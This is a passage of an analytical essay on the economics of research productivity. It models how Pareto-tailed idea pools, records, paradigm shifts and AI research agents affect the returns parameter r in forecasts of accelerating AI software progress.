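The effect of repeated renewal on r depends on when new pools open. If a new pool opens after every 10,000 draws and each multiplies the frontier by 100, a constant number of researchers would produce exponential growth, and r would rise without limit. r averages out to a constant only if new pools become harder to reach at a particular rate. For example, if each pool gives a tenfold gain and the research stock must grow a hundredfold before the next one opens, r averages 0.5.

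### When the tail exponent changes

A new exponent has a permanent effect, but it can be hard to notice at first. Suppose researchers make 10,000 draws from a pool with a = 2, then switch to a pool with a = 1. Ideas in the new pool are typically much worse, and the chance that one exceeds x is 0.01/x. At the current frontier of 100, a draw from either pool has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a record.

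| Further draws | Frontier if researchers stay | Frontier if they switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 141 | 162 |
| 100,000 | 332 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,005 | 10,000 |

By the last row, r has risen from 0.5 to about 1, and it stays there. A switch to a pool of ideas with a thinner tail is less likely to be permanent. The new pool's better typical ideas may bring quick gains, but researchers would eventually do better by going back to the old pool, if they still could.

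A new paradigm can change the exponent by letting researchers improve parts of a technique separately. In the earlier example of a cost made up of three parts, this would triple r, from 1/3 to 1, without itself lowering the cost of any part.

The tail also gets fatter in Chen's growth model, but there the reason is that Chen assumes more productive firms draw from better distributions, so the leaders keep pulling ahead. In earlier search models, all firms draw from the same distribution, so the most productive firms gain least from each search. Chen's model shows how a tail could get fatter over time, but its exponent describes differences between firms, not between ideas.

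### When research improves the distribution

Research can also raise the quality of future ideas continuously. Suppose the scale of the distribution grows as K^γ, so that each doubling of the research stock multiplies the quality of the typical new idea by 2^γ. Draw number k then exceeds x with probability k^(γa) × x^(−a). Adding these up over K draws gives the expected number above x, which is about K^(1 + γa) × x^(−a) / (1 + γa). The frontier is roughly where this number equals one:

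Z ≈ constant × K^(γ + 1/a)

So r is constant and equals γ + 1/a. With a = 4 and γ = 1, r is 1.25, enough for the feedback loop to accelerate without end. Yet at any given time the average idea has finite quality, and the median record improves on the previous one by only 19%. Records are also more common. Draw K is a record with probability (1 + γa)/K, which in this example is five times the 1/K for a fixed pool.

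Kortum's 1997 version of his model seems to belong here because, according to *Innovation as a search process*, its distribution improves at a rate that depends on how much research people do. Kortum writes in his abstract that, with Pareto draws, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the research stock, so r is constant. If the tail exponent is fixed, both statements can be true in the long run only if the scale follows a power of the research stock, such as K^γ. A constant r in such a model reflects the spillovers as well as the tail, so 1/r is no longer the tail exponent.

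Why would the scale follow a power of K? Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, offer a reason, which is that new ideas build on existing ones. In their model, each new idea combines an original component with an insight from a technique already in use:

quality of the new idea = original component × (quality of the existing technique)^b

The original component has a Pareto tail with exponent a. (b is their β, renamed because β already has another meaning in the standard growth equation.) If b is 0.5, building on a technique four times as good makes the new idea twice as good on average. If b is 0, the quality of new ideas doesn't depend on old ones, and the model reduces to a version of Kortum's with a fixed distribution.

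In the simplest version, insights come at random from the best techniques for all goods, so their quality rises in proportion to the frontier. The scale of new ideas is then proportional to Z^b. Since Z grows as K^r, γ equals b × r. Substituting this into r = γ + 1/a gives:

r = 1 / (a × (1 − b))

| Strength of building on old ideas (b) | r if a = 4 | r if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
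| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 |

In the standard growth equation, β becomes a × (1 − b). A low β can therefore mean that the tail is fat or that new ideas gain a lot from old ones. For example, Forethought's median β of 0.25 could come from a tail exponent of 2.5 and a b of 0.9. The median record would then be 32% better than the previous best, whereas with a fixed pool and the same β it would be sixteen times the previous best.

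Nobody has measured b for AI research, and when b is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects on r. Buera and Oberfield built their model to study how countries learn from the goods they import. They simulated productivity growth from 1962 to 2000 with various values of b, and trade explained the most variation between countries at intermediate values. Their preferred calibration explained more than twice as much as a model without learning. That supports a value of b between 0 and 1, but they call their own strategy for setting b "heroic." Learning from imports may also be quite unlike how researchers in a single field build on one another's work.

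If b reaches 1, r is no longer constant. *Innovation as a search process* analyzes such a case, where the worst new idea is always a fixed fraction of the frontier. If that fraction is one half and a = 2, one draw in four beats the frontier, however advanced the technology is. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth, and r rises without limit.

Van Bochove also gets growth from a rising minimum, but in his model the minimum rises only after researchers have run enough experiments at the current level of technology and then tested enough hypotheses to explain the results. Growth continues even if the population is constant, and its rate depends mainly on the tail exponent and on how quickly basic researchers learn to develop and test hypotheses. Van Bochove treats the values of these parameters as unknown, so the model identifies what would have to be measured but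 doesn't predict how fast the distribution improves.

### When paradigms are draws too

Paradigms differ in quality, and researchers cannot know in advance which will be best. Suppose the quality of a paradigm has a Pareto tail with exponent p, and the quality of an idea is its paradigm's quality multiplied by a separate draw with exponent a. An idea can be outstanding because its paradigm is exceptional or because it is exceptional within its paradigm. At very high qualities, the factor with the fatter tail accounts for nearly all such ideas, so the tail exponent of idea quality is the smaller of p and a.

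This is true even if the tail within each paradigm is thin. Suppose p is 2, ideas within a paradigm follow an exponential distribution, and each paradigm gets 1,000 draws. The frontier is about 76 after 100 paradigms and 760 after 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in research raises the frontier tenfold, and r is 0.5. Within any one paradigm, r falls to 0.14 by the thousandth draw. Thin-tailed paradigms can therefore produce constant returns if researchers keep trying new ones.

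The result depends on how often researchers move to a new paradigm. If the number of paradigms grows only with the square root of the total number of draws, r falls towards 0.25 in this example. If researchers stay in one paradigm, r falls towards zero.

This model is compatible with Jones's view that one fixed distribution can cover all past and future technologies. But draws from the same paradigm share its quality, so they are not independent, and progress comes in bursts. The model still assumes a Pareto tail, but for the quality of paradigms, which are much scarcer than ideas. Among ten paradigms, only about three would be the best so far when researchers first tried them. If p is 2, the quality of the best of the ten would lie between 0.6 and 4.4 times its typical value 90% of the time. A field that has had only a few paradigms therefore provides little evidence about p.

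### What can a single history distinguish?

A graph of the frontier against the research stock shows r but not its cause. In each row of the next table, r is 0.5 and the frontier rises 32-fold as the research stock grows from 1,000 draws to a million.

| Tail exponent (a) | Growth of the scale (γ) | Expected records | Median improvement from a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 14 | 19% |
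| 10 | 0.4 | 35 | 7% |

The number and size of records can distinguish a fixed pool with a fat tail from an improving pool with a thinner one, but not an improving pool from separate components whose gains multiply. The last row, for example, would look the same if the distribution never changed and the technology had five components, each with a tail exponent of 10. To tell these two cases apart, someone would have to find out whether researchers who know about earlier discoveries draw better ideas than those who don't.

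A sudden jump is easiest to interpret when earlier records were small. The October 2026 speedrun record, which made training six times as fast, followed 74 small improvements from January 2025 onwards. Those small improvements make luck an implausible explanation for the jump, so the distribution almost certainly changed. Luck would be a plausible explanation if a were 2, because one record in 36 would then be at least that large.

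We can use later records to tell how the distribution changed. If adding hints speeds up every version of the training code by the same factor, later improvements should return to their earlier average of 1.6%. If the hints opened a new pool of ideas, contestants should find a cluster of improvements to the hints, and these should become rarer as contestants try more ideas. If the tail exponent has fallen, later improvements should be permanently larger.

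A fresh pool is hard to tell apart from a permanently higher r until research in the new pool amounts to several times all earlier research. Researchers who know when the new pool opened can avoid the wait by counting only the draws made since then. This is harder when several paradigms overlap, or when people disagree about what counts as a new one.

A single history is least informative about whether the distribution improves because of research in the field or because of something else that happened at the same time. In Evenson and Kislev's steady state, basic research raises every yield by a constant amount each period, regardless of how much applied research is done. Suppose that amount is 0.1 and individual yields follow an exponential distribution whose average is 1 above the minimum. The best yield settles about 2.3 above the minimum with one trial per period, and about 3.9 above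 it with five. In both cases, the minimum and the best yield then rise together by 0.1 per period, so more applied research raises the level of yields but not their long-run growth.

Whether ideas improve because of outside advances or the field's own research matters if AI speeds up research. Suppose that a is 2, the research stock doubles every year, and outside advances, such as new hardware, double the quality of new ideas every two years. The outside advances add 0.5 to the measured r, making it 1. If AI researchers then double the stock every month while the outside advances continue at their old pace, those advances add only 1/24 per doubling of research, and r falls to about 0.54. If the earlier improvement had come from the field's own research, r would have stayed at 1. The earlier data fit both explanations because the research stock had always doubled every year.

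## Do records of progress show the pool of ideas being renewed?

Counting records is the simplest way to check whether researchers are still drawing from the same pool. Under the 1/K rule, independent draws from one fixed distribution produce about ln n + 0.577 records in n attempts. If a field has set far more records than that, either its pool has changed or its attempts are not independent.

### What a count can reveal

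Krug points out in *Records in a changing world* that this test needs no assumption about the distribution. A thousand attempts should produce 7.5 records on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the chance of 20 or more is below 1 in 10,000.

A count of records can show that a pool of ideas is not fixed, but we can't use it to infer anything about the tail of the idea-quality distribution or the returns parameter r, which also depends on how large the records are.

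When the distribution changes over time, its tail does affect the number of records. Krug worked out this effect for a distribution that widens steadily. In the table, "widening" means that its scale grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The formulas give the long-run pattern.

| Source of the attempts | Records after n attempts | Growth in records from 1,000 attempts to a million |
|---|---|---|
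| Fixed pool, any tail | ln n | 1.9 times |
| Widening Pareto (a = 2) | 3 ln n | About 2 times |
| Widening exponential | ½ (ln n)² | About 4 times |
| Widening uniform | Proportional to √n | About 32 times |
| Random walk | Proportional to √n | About 32 times |
| Constant chance of a record | Proportional to n | 1,000 times |

In a random walk, each attempt starts from the previous one and moves up or down by a random amount. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) reviews this case to show how strong dependence between attempts affects records. A thousand steps produce about 36 records on average, even though every step comes from the same distribution. More records than independent draws would produce may therefore mean only that each attempt builds on the last, not that researchers have found a new pool of ideas. If the dependence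 fades quickly, Godrèche and colleagues expect the long-run count to resemble that of independent draws.

The Pareto rows matter most for forecasts. A constant r can come from a fixed Pareto pool, from a Pareto pool whose scale grows as a power of the research stock, or from a fixed number of Pareto components multiplied together. In all three cases, the number of records grows in proportion to ln n. If records accumulate much faster than that over a long period, and the number of attempts is a fair measure of the number of draws, then none of the three can explain the constant r.

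### Records on 6,700 tasks

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. Yin and Wang could identify every record because each task has a measure of performance, such as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting or the speed of a Formula 1 car. The last column below applies the fixed-pool formula to a task of average length.

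| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task | Records expected from a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 | 7.6 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 | 4.3 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 | 3.9 |
| Computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 | 222 | 6.0 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 | 8.5 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 | 6.7 |
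| Programming contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 | 8.4 |
| Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 | 10.1 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 | 3.8 |

In all nine fields, records accumulated faster than ln n but more slowly than n. Independent draws from a fixed pool therefore don't describe any of the fields. Neither does the opposite assumption, common in models of cultural evolution, that each new attempt has a constant chance of beating the best one so far.

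AI has the thinnest evidence of the scientific fields. It comes from Papers with Code, a website that tracked results on AI benchmarks, and makes up only 0.15% of the attempts. With 27 attempts, a fixed pool would produce 3.9 records on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single task provides very little evidence. Averaging over 385 tasks can reveal an excess of records, but tasks this short cannot show whether the excess would last for thousands of attempts.

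Yin and Wang also found that the waits between records were very uneven, with some long gaps and some records in quick succession. Even a fixed pool produces long gaps, so they are not evidence that the pool has changed or run out of better ideas. After n attempts on a fixed pool, the chance that the next record takes more than w further attempts is n/(n + w). After 1,000 attempts, for example, there is a 10% chance that the next record takes over 9,000 further attempts.

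The bursts are more informative, because with a fixed pool the time since the last record doesn't help to predict the next one. In the data, a task is more likely to get a new record soon if its last one was recent than if it was long ago. The number of records also varies far more between tasks in the same field than it would with a fixed pool. This variation counts against Krug's widening distributions too, since his simulations of them produced less variation than independent random events would.

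Differences between tasks could explain some of this. If some benchmarks are easier to improve on than others, the ones with recent records will tend to be the easy ones, and their next records will come sooner. The pooled data would then show bursts even if no individual task had them.

### Why refinements supply most records

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which each solution has many components, and its performance is a weighted sum of their scores. Some attempts are radical resets, which draw new scores for every component. The rest are refinements, which redraw the score of only one component of the best solution so far. When a refinement succeeds, researchers move on to the next component.

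A refinement succeeds only if it beats the component's existing version. If both are drawn from the same distribution, the chance that the first w tries all fail is 1/(w + 1). Half of all components improve on the first try, but one in a hundred is still unimproved after 99. Over n attempts, these rare long waits raise the average to about ln n tries per success. Refinements therefore produce about n/ln n records, so going from a thousand attempts to a million would increase the number of records 500-fold.

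Each reset is an independent draw of a whole solution, so resets produce only about ln n records. If only one attempt in ten is a refinement, Yin and Wang's formula gives about 14 records from refinements and 6 from resets after a thousand attempts, and about 7,200 and 12 after a million.

Yin and Wang compare the resets in their model to paradigm shifts, but a new paradigm can give researchers access to better ideas than before, while every reset draws from the same distribution. Researchers in the model keep setting records because it has an unlimited supply of unrefined components. If they divided a million refinements equally among only 100 components, they would set about 980 records instead of 72,000. The model therefore explains the data through renewal within a shared approach, as people move from one part of a design to the next, and it works only while unrefined parts remain.

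Two tests support the emphasis on refinement. In the programming contests, organisers at first let everyone see the leading solutions immediately, but later hid all solutions for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in open phases as in closed ones of the same length. In data science contests where solutions stay hidden, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate. Everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n, as it would for independent draws from a fixed pool. Record holders may also be better contestants, so their advantage may not come entirely from seeing the best solution.

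The nanoGPT speedrun is also an open contest, which may help explain how it reached 93 records. Yin and Wang predict that progress among developers of the most advanced AI systems will likewise be faster where companies publish their models and methods, but they have not tested this.

### Why the counts do not give r

Returns depend on the number of records multiplied by their average size. Suppose r is 0.5 and records arrive at the rate in Yin and Wang's model, about 1/ln n per attempt. After a thousand attempts, one attempt in seven sets a record, and the average record has to raise the frontier by about 0.35%. After a million, one attempt in fourteen sets a record, and the average record has to raise the frontier by about 0.0007%. r would rise if records shrank more slowly than this and fall if they shrank faster, so the same number of records is compatible with any value of r.

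In the model, the component scores lie between 0 and 1, so performance has a ceiling however many records researchers set. A field can therefore set records more and more often while its returns fall towards zero.

The counts also treat every attempt as equal, although one may take an afternoon and another a year. Researchers may also make many private attempts for each one they publish. Krug describes a model that Yang devised for Olympic records, in which the number of attempts grows because each Games draws on a larger population of athletes. Yang estimated that this population grew by 8% between Games. Even if the distribution of talent stayed fixed, this growth would give each Games about a 7% chance of a new record, but actual records were much more frequent.

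AI benchmarks could have the same problem. Suppose each published result comes from 1% more private trials than the one before, starting from a single trial. A fixed pool would then produce about 15 records in a thousand published results, instead of 7.5. If researchers mostly publish results that beat the previous best, the excess would be even larger. AI developers can also set benchmark records by using more computing power, without a new idea.

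The AI data are therefore better evidence against the simplest model of research than for any particular kind of renewal. The Kaggle data are stronger on this point because they include unsuccessful submissions, thousands per contest. But Kaggle contestants work on a fixed problem for a limited time, and their field may have more untouched components than one that researchers have studied for decades.

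### Do stronger AI breakthroughs run out sooner?

Records within a single task cannot show what happens when a field moves to a new approach. AI research has had three recent breakthroughs that might have opened new pools: AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012; the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models; and large language models. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each one raised the number of ideas the field could support, but that a steeper decline followed each time.

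One study analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated every distinct noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea is born when its noun first becomes stable and dies after three consecutive years in which the noun is not stable, though it can later return.

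The share of newborn ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined each time. After each breakthrough, the total number of living ideas followed an S-shaped curve towards a higher ceiling and later dropped below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. After large language models, the number seemed to start falling before it reached the new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues consider that result provisional. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes, the imaging method cryo-EM and the AI system AlphaFold.

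They blame the decline on concentration. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas that the current one does not already include, a field that converges on one approach uses up the variety it will need later. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

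Lu and colleagues add a simulation in which scientists who submit more papers also review more. Five prolific scientists and 95 others submit papers for 120 rounds, and the accepted topics gradually cluster around the tastes of the prolific five. The simulation shows how a reviewing rule could narrow a field, but Lu and colleagues chose its settings by hand and don't offer it as a prediction.

The evidence that attention narrowed is much stronger than the evidence that ideas ran out faster. Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with six adjustable numbers separately to each cycle, but the AlexNet cycle lasted only from 2012 to 2017, giving at most six yearly counts. A curve this flexible can fit almost any six counts. The latest figures are also less reliable because a noun is stable in 2024 only if enough papers use it in 2025, and the data came from a database snapshot made in December 2025.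 Papers missing from the snapshot would make ideas seem to disappear.

The comparison also covers only three breakthroughs, each later and more powerful than the one before. It cannot separate the effect of a more powerful breakthrough from that of a larger field or a more recent date.

Even a real fall in the number of ideas would not show that r had fallen. Counting new nouns does not measure the quality of the ideas they name, and a noun can disappear because researchers have solved a problem or renamed a method. Software efficiency could keep improving while the vocabulary shrinks. Large language models are a case against the strongest reading of the argument, since developers built them from Transformers while researchers' attention was already narrowing. That breakthrough needed more work within the dominant approach, although a successor to the Transformer might need something else.

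### Topics that fade while a field grows

Economics has a longer history of topics replacing one another. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) identified 90 topics from the wording of more than 300,000 economics articles published between 1950 and 2020. For 62 of them, the share of articles touching on the topic rose to a single peak and then fell. Five topics declined throughout the period, and eight grew throughout.

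The number of articles on a typical topic kept rising after the topic's share had peaked. Citations per article rose too, and measures of their originality did not fall. New pairings of topics kept appearing at a steady rate. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ideas eventually get harder to find within each topic, but not in the field as a whole.

Their data only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. The number of articles grew by 3.2% a year, so if new pairings appeared at a constant rate, the number of new pairings per article halved about every 22 years. A fixed pool of ideas with exponentially growing research would produce the same pattern, just as it produced a flat number of patents in Kortum's model. The number of authors grew faster than the number of articles, by 4.7% a year, which Aghion and colleagues attribute to authors publishing more of their work outside the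 356 journals in the study.

The evidence of decline within a topic is also hard to interpret. Aghion and colleagues count each article towards its ten most important topics, so the shares always add up to the same total. When one topic gains share, others must lose it, even if good ideas in them are as easy to find as before. Economists may also leave a topic because another has become more interesting. The study shows clearly that attention moves on, but we cannot tell from publication counts whether the old pool was running down.

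### Inventors moving apart

Research productivity can fall even if no pool of ideas is running out. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, attributes about 40% of the long-run decline in US research productivity to inventors working on increasingly different things.

In their model, possible inventions lie around a circle, and each inventor sells to the firms nearby. As knowledge grows, the circle gets larger and it costs more to reach the frontier. Inventors need larger territories to cover that cost, so they move apart and invest more in each invention. They also learn less from one another, because knowledge spreads mainly between neighbours.

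The best evidence that inventors' work has become less similar comes from interferences, legal cases in which two inventors independently claim the same invention. Interferences affected 2.71% of US patents between 1864 and 1901 but only 0.05% between 1998 and 2014. Ganguli and colleagues found the same trend when they used modern language models to compare the wording of more than 11 million patents, after testing the models on known cases of similar inventions. An older method called TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, shows the opposite trend.

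That reversal is a reason for caution about the AI study, because Lu and colleagues used TF-IDF to choose the keywords in their measure of attention. The problem may not affect their result, since they measured how unevenly papers use keywords, not how similar the papers are. Their result also held when they changed the number of keywords per paper, but that check still relied on TF-IDF.

Ganguli and colleagues measure research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by research spending. By their calculation, it fell by 5.6% a year from 1948 to 2015. Research spending grew by 4.0% a year, which accounts for most of the fall. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the rest.

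| Cause | Contribution to the yearly decline (percentage points) | Due to spreading out? |
|---|---|---|
| More inventors covering more territory | 1.33 | Yes |
| More investment in each invention | 0.92 | Yes |
| Productivity growth lost as inventors move apart | 0.11 | Yes |
| Rising cost of each further improvement | 0.92 | No |
| Rising cost of reaching the frontier | 0.83 | No |
| Other causes of slower productivity growth | 1.49 | No |

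The three spatial causes add up to 2.36 points, or 42% of the total. Under other assumptions about costs, the share ranges from 33% to 58%. Only the 0.11 comes from a statistical estimate of how distance affects productivity growth. For the other two, Ganguli and colleagues use their model's formulas to divide up the growth in research spending. Two entries in the table are equal at 0.92 because the model assumes that the cost of an invention rises with the square of its quality. The 42% therefore depends on the model being right, and the patent data do not directly test how the model divides up the growth.

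The largest spatial cause of falling research productivity is a form of renewal. New territory opens and inventors move into it, but each invention helps only the firms near it, so total spending rises faster than average productivity. An economy can therefore keep finding new pools of ideas while its measured research productivity falls. Software efficiency has a narrower frontier than the whole economy, and a forecaster can leave out research aimed at other goals. So an r estimated from economy-wide data may be too low for AI software, even if idea quality has the same tail in both.

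If the fall in interferences means that fewer inventors duplicate one another's ideas, the exponent λ may also have risen over time. If researchers' attention in AI really has narrowed since 2017, λ has fallen there, because more teams working on the same approach are more likely to test the same ideas. A lower λ would reduce measured returns to research effort even if the pool of ideas had not changed.

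## Do AI researchers draw more ideas, choose better ones or reach different ones?

People did nearly all the research behind today's estimates of the returns parameter r. Those estimates carry over to AI researchers only if AI searches the same pool of ideas in the same way. AI researchers could test more ideas than people, choose better ideas to test, or think of ideas that people would miss. Under a Pareto tail, extra tests and better choices raise the frontier without changing r. A change in reach, meaning which ideas researchers can draw at all, can change r.

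### What a good choice is worth

So far, every draw has been an idea that someone tests. Suppose instead that an AI system thinks of m ideas, predicts which is best and tests only that one. If its predictions are perfect, K tests find the best of m × K ideas. Under a Pareto tail with exponent a, the frontier becomes:

Z ≈ (m × K)^(1/a) = m^(1/a) × K^(1/a)

Testing the best of m ideas each time therefore multiplies the frontier by m^(1/a), as running m times as many tests would, and r is still 1/a. The table compares 1,000 tests of random ideas with 1,000 tests in which each idea is the best of 100.

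| Distribution | Frontier, random ideas | Frontier, best of 100 | Gain | r, random ideas | r, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (a = 2) | 31.6 | 316 | 10 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pareto (a = 10) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 times | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 22.0 | 71 | 3.2 times | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 11.5 | 1.7 times | 0.145 | 0.087 |

Under the thinner tails, better choice lowers r, because it takes researchers to the point they would otherwise have reached after 100,000 tests.

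The gain is a one-off unless choice keeps improving. Suppose better software also makes better choices, so that m grows as Z^φ. As long as φ is below a, the returns parameter becomes:

r = 1 / (a − φ)

If φ is 1, each doubling of the frontier doubles m. That raises r from 0.5 to 1 when a = 2, but only from 0.1 to 0.11 when a = 10.

If AI researchers keep getting better at choosing ideas, growth could keep accelerating even with a fixed number of experiments a year, which would otherwise slow growth under every Pareto tail. The frontier then diverges if φ is greater than a. This is hard to achieve when the tail is thin. With a = 10, m would have to grow more than 1,024-fold each time the frontier doubled.

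### Choice needs structure

Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* describes ideas as locations on a landscape that researchers can see only where they have run a test. If the landscape is random, each idea's quality is independent of the others'. Past tests then reveal nothing about untested ideas, so no one can predict which of them are good, and researchers need no intelligence beyond remembering what they have tried. In this case AI can still make each test cheaper or faster, but it cannot reduce the number of tests needed, so m stays at 1.

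A landscape can also be rugged, so that neighbouring ideas resemble one another but distant ones do not. A simple rule that uses only the nearest tests then gives the best prediction. Intelligence matters most on a regular landscape, where hidden patterns connect distant ideas. A system that finds these patterns can rule out most candidates without testing them. Cunningham's example is protein folding.

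His examples of random landscapes include plant breeding, at least when breeders simply pick the best plants from the last crop. Whether breeding fits that category may also depend on what breeders know. The Barbados sugarcane programmes needed far fewer seedlings per success once breeders chose the parent plants.

Kortum's search model assumes a random landscape. Cunningham notes the odd implication that any given idea is as likely to come early as late, so a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the Transformer.

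In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model a structured search in which a predictive model gives every untested design a probability of success. Researchers test the most promising design first and work down the list until one succeeds or the next is not worth the cost of testing. If 10 of 1,000 designs work, finding one by testing in random order takes 91 tests on average. If a model produces a shortlist of 50 that includes five of the working designs, the average falls to 8.5. Better predictions also make testing capacity more of a bottleneck, so Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the gain may be lost without more investment in testing.

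AI research seems to have some structure that agents can use. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Partway through each run, they compared an agent that kept its memory with a fresh one that received only the current solution. For six of the seven models, memory improved the next solution by an average of 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a random landscape, where past results don't help predict new ones, memory would help only by preventing repeated tests. Some of the benefit came from mundane sources, such as reusing settings that had worked, and in a minority of cases memory made results worse because the agent stuck to a mistaken conclusion.

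### How well do models choose?

The evidence on whether models choose better ideas depends on what they have to choose between. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. That is barely better than guessing, which would score between 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

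In the search model, picking the better of two ideas with accuracy q makes each test worth 2q random draws. A test is worth 1.2 draws at 60% accuracy and 1.54 at 77%. Small advantages can compound if generating ideas takes little effort. In a knockout tournament of 1,024 ideas, the best idea has to survive ten rounds, so testing the winner is worth 1,024 × q^10 random draws. That is about 6 draws at 60% accuracy and 75 at 77%. But this assumes that errors in different rounds are independent, and an AI model that ranks an idea wrongly once will probably do so again.

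Models do much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts set the standard. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that standard with less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

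This multiplier plays the same role as m, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the time available for experiments. For the leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A year at the recent pace would make each experiment worth 16 times as many draws, which would raise the frontier fourfold if a is 2. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the probability that better choice of experiments would be enough to sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this substitution naive.

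The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so they have not accelerated in the same way. In a single Pareto pool, the ratio of the two doubling times would stay constant at a, but here it rose from about 1 to about 5. Models have become much faster at reaching a good result, but their ability to surpass it has not improved as much. The tasks also give quick feedback, unlike large training runs.

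*TasteVal* and *TASTE* may disagree partly because *TasteVal* measures results, while *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. It is also easier to choose the next experiment after seeing the last one's results than to judge a whole proposal in advance.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty built a model in which AI agents are fast but have limited reach. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only a share h, the low ones. Let H and A be the amounts spent on people and agents, and let u and v be the rates at which they find unpicked apples. Then:

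share of apples left = h × e^(−uH − vA) + (1 − h) × e^(−uH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick. (The original uses λ for h.) In the next table's example, agents can reach 60% of the apples and pick them five times as fast as people, so h = 0.6, u = 1 and v = 5.

| Amount spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
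|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 59% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 60% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 60% |

Agents make progress quickly at first but soon plateau. They match people at 0.9 units of spending, but doubling that takes people to 83% and agents only to 60%, because the extra agents look for the same easy-to-find ideas. Adding a second agent can therefore help less than adding a second person, even if the first agent was as good as the first person.

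The cheapest strategy in this example is to spend the first 0.36 units on agents and the rest on people. Agents produce a single jump, and people then continue at the same proportional rate as before. If only people have worked on an algorithm, agents can add at most the equivalent of 0.92 units of human work, however much people have already done. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work.

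Kortum's model describes the state of knowledge with a single number, the frontier, but the apple-picking model needs both the share of low apples left and the share of high ones. Suppose two algorithms each have half their apples left. People worked on the first, leaving 30% of all its apples within agents' reach and 20% above it. Agents worked on the second, leaving 10% within reach and 40% above it. New agents can cut what remains to 20% of all apples on the first algorithm but only to 40% on the second. Someone who knew only the two algorithms' efficiency would expect the same progress on both.

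Cunningham and Shetty also fit their model into the standard growth equation. Human effort then has constant returns, while the returns to agents' effort keep falling. An estimate of r from human research could therefore be accurate for people but much too high for any one generation of agents.

Later generations of agents may reach higher. In a simple version of the model where agents improve their successors, progress sustains itself only if reaching one point higher yields enough new apples to raise the next generation's reach by more than one point. This condition can hold at one height and fail at another, so progress could stall and restart. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it assumes that picking one apple never makes another grow.

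### Many small changes

Agents' work up to mid-2026 mostly looks like fast, shallow search. In March, Andrej Karpathy ran an agent for two days on the code for training a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%, or roughly half a percent each. Most of the examples Cunningham and Shetty list are adjustments to known settings, and one kind was just a change of random seed. Karpathy had not found the improvements by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. The agent's main advantage was the number of changes it could try.

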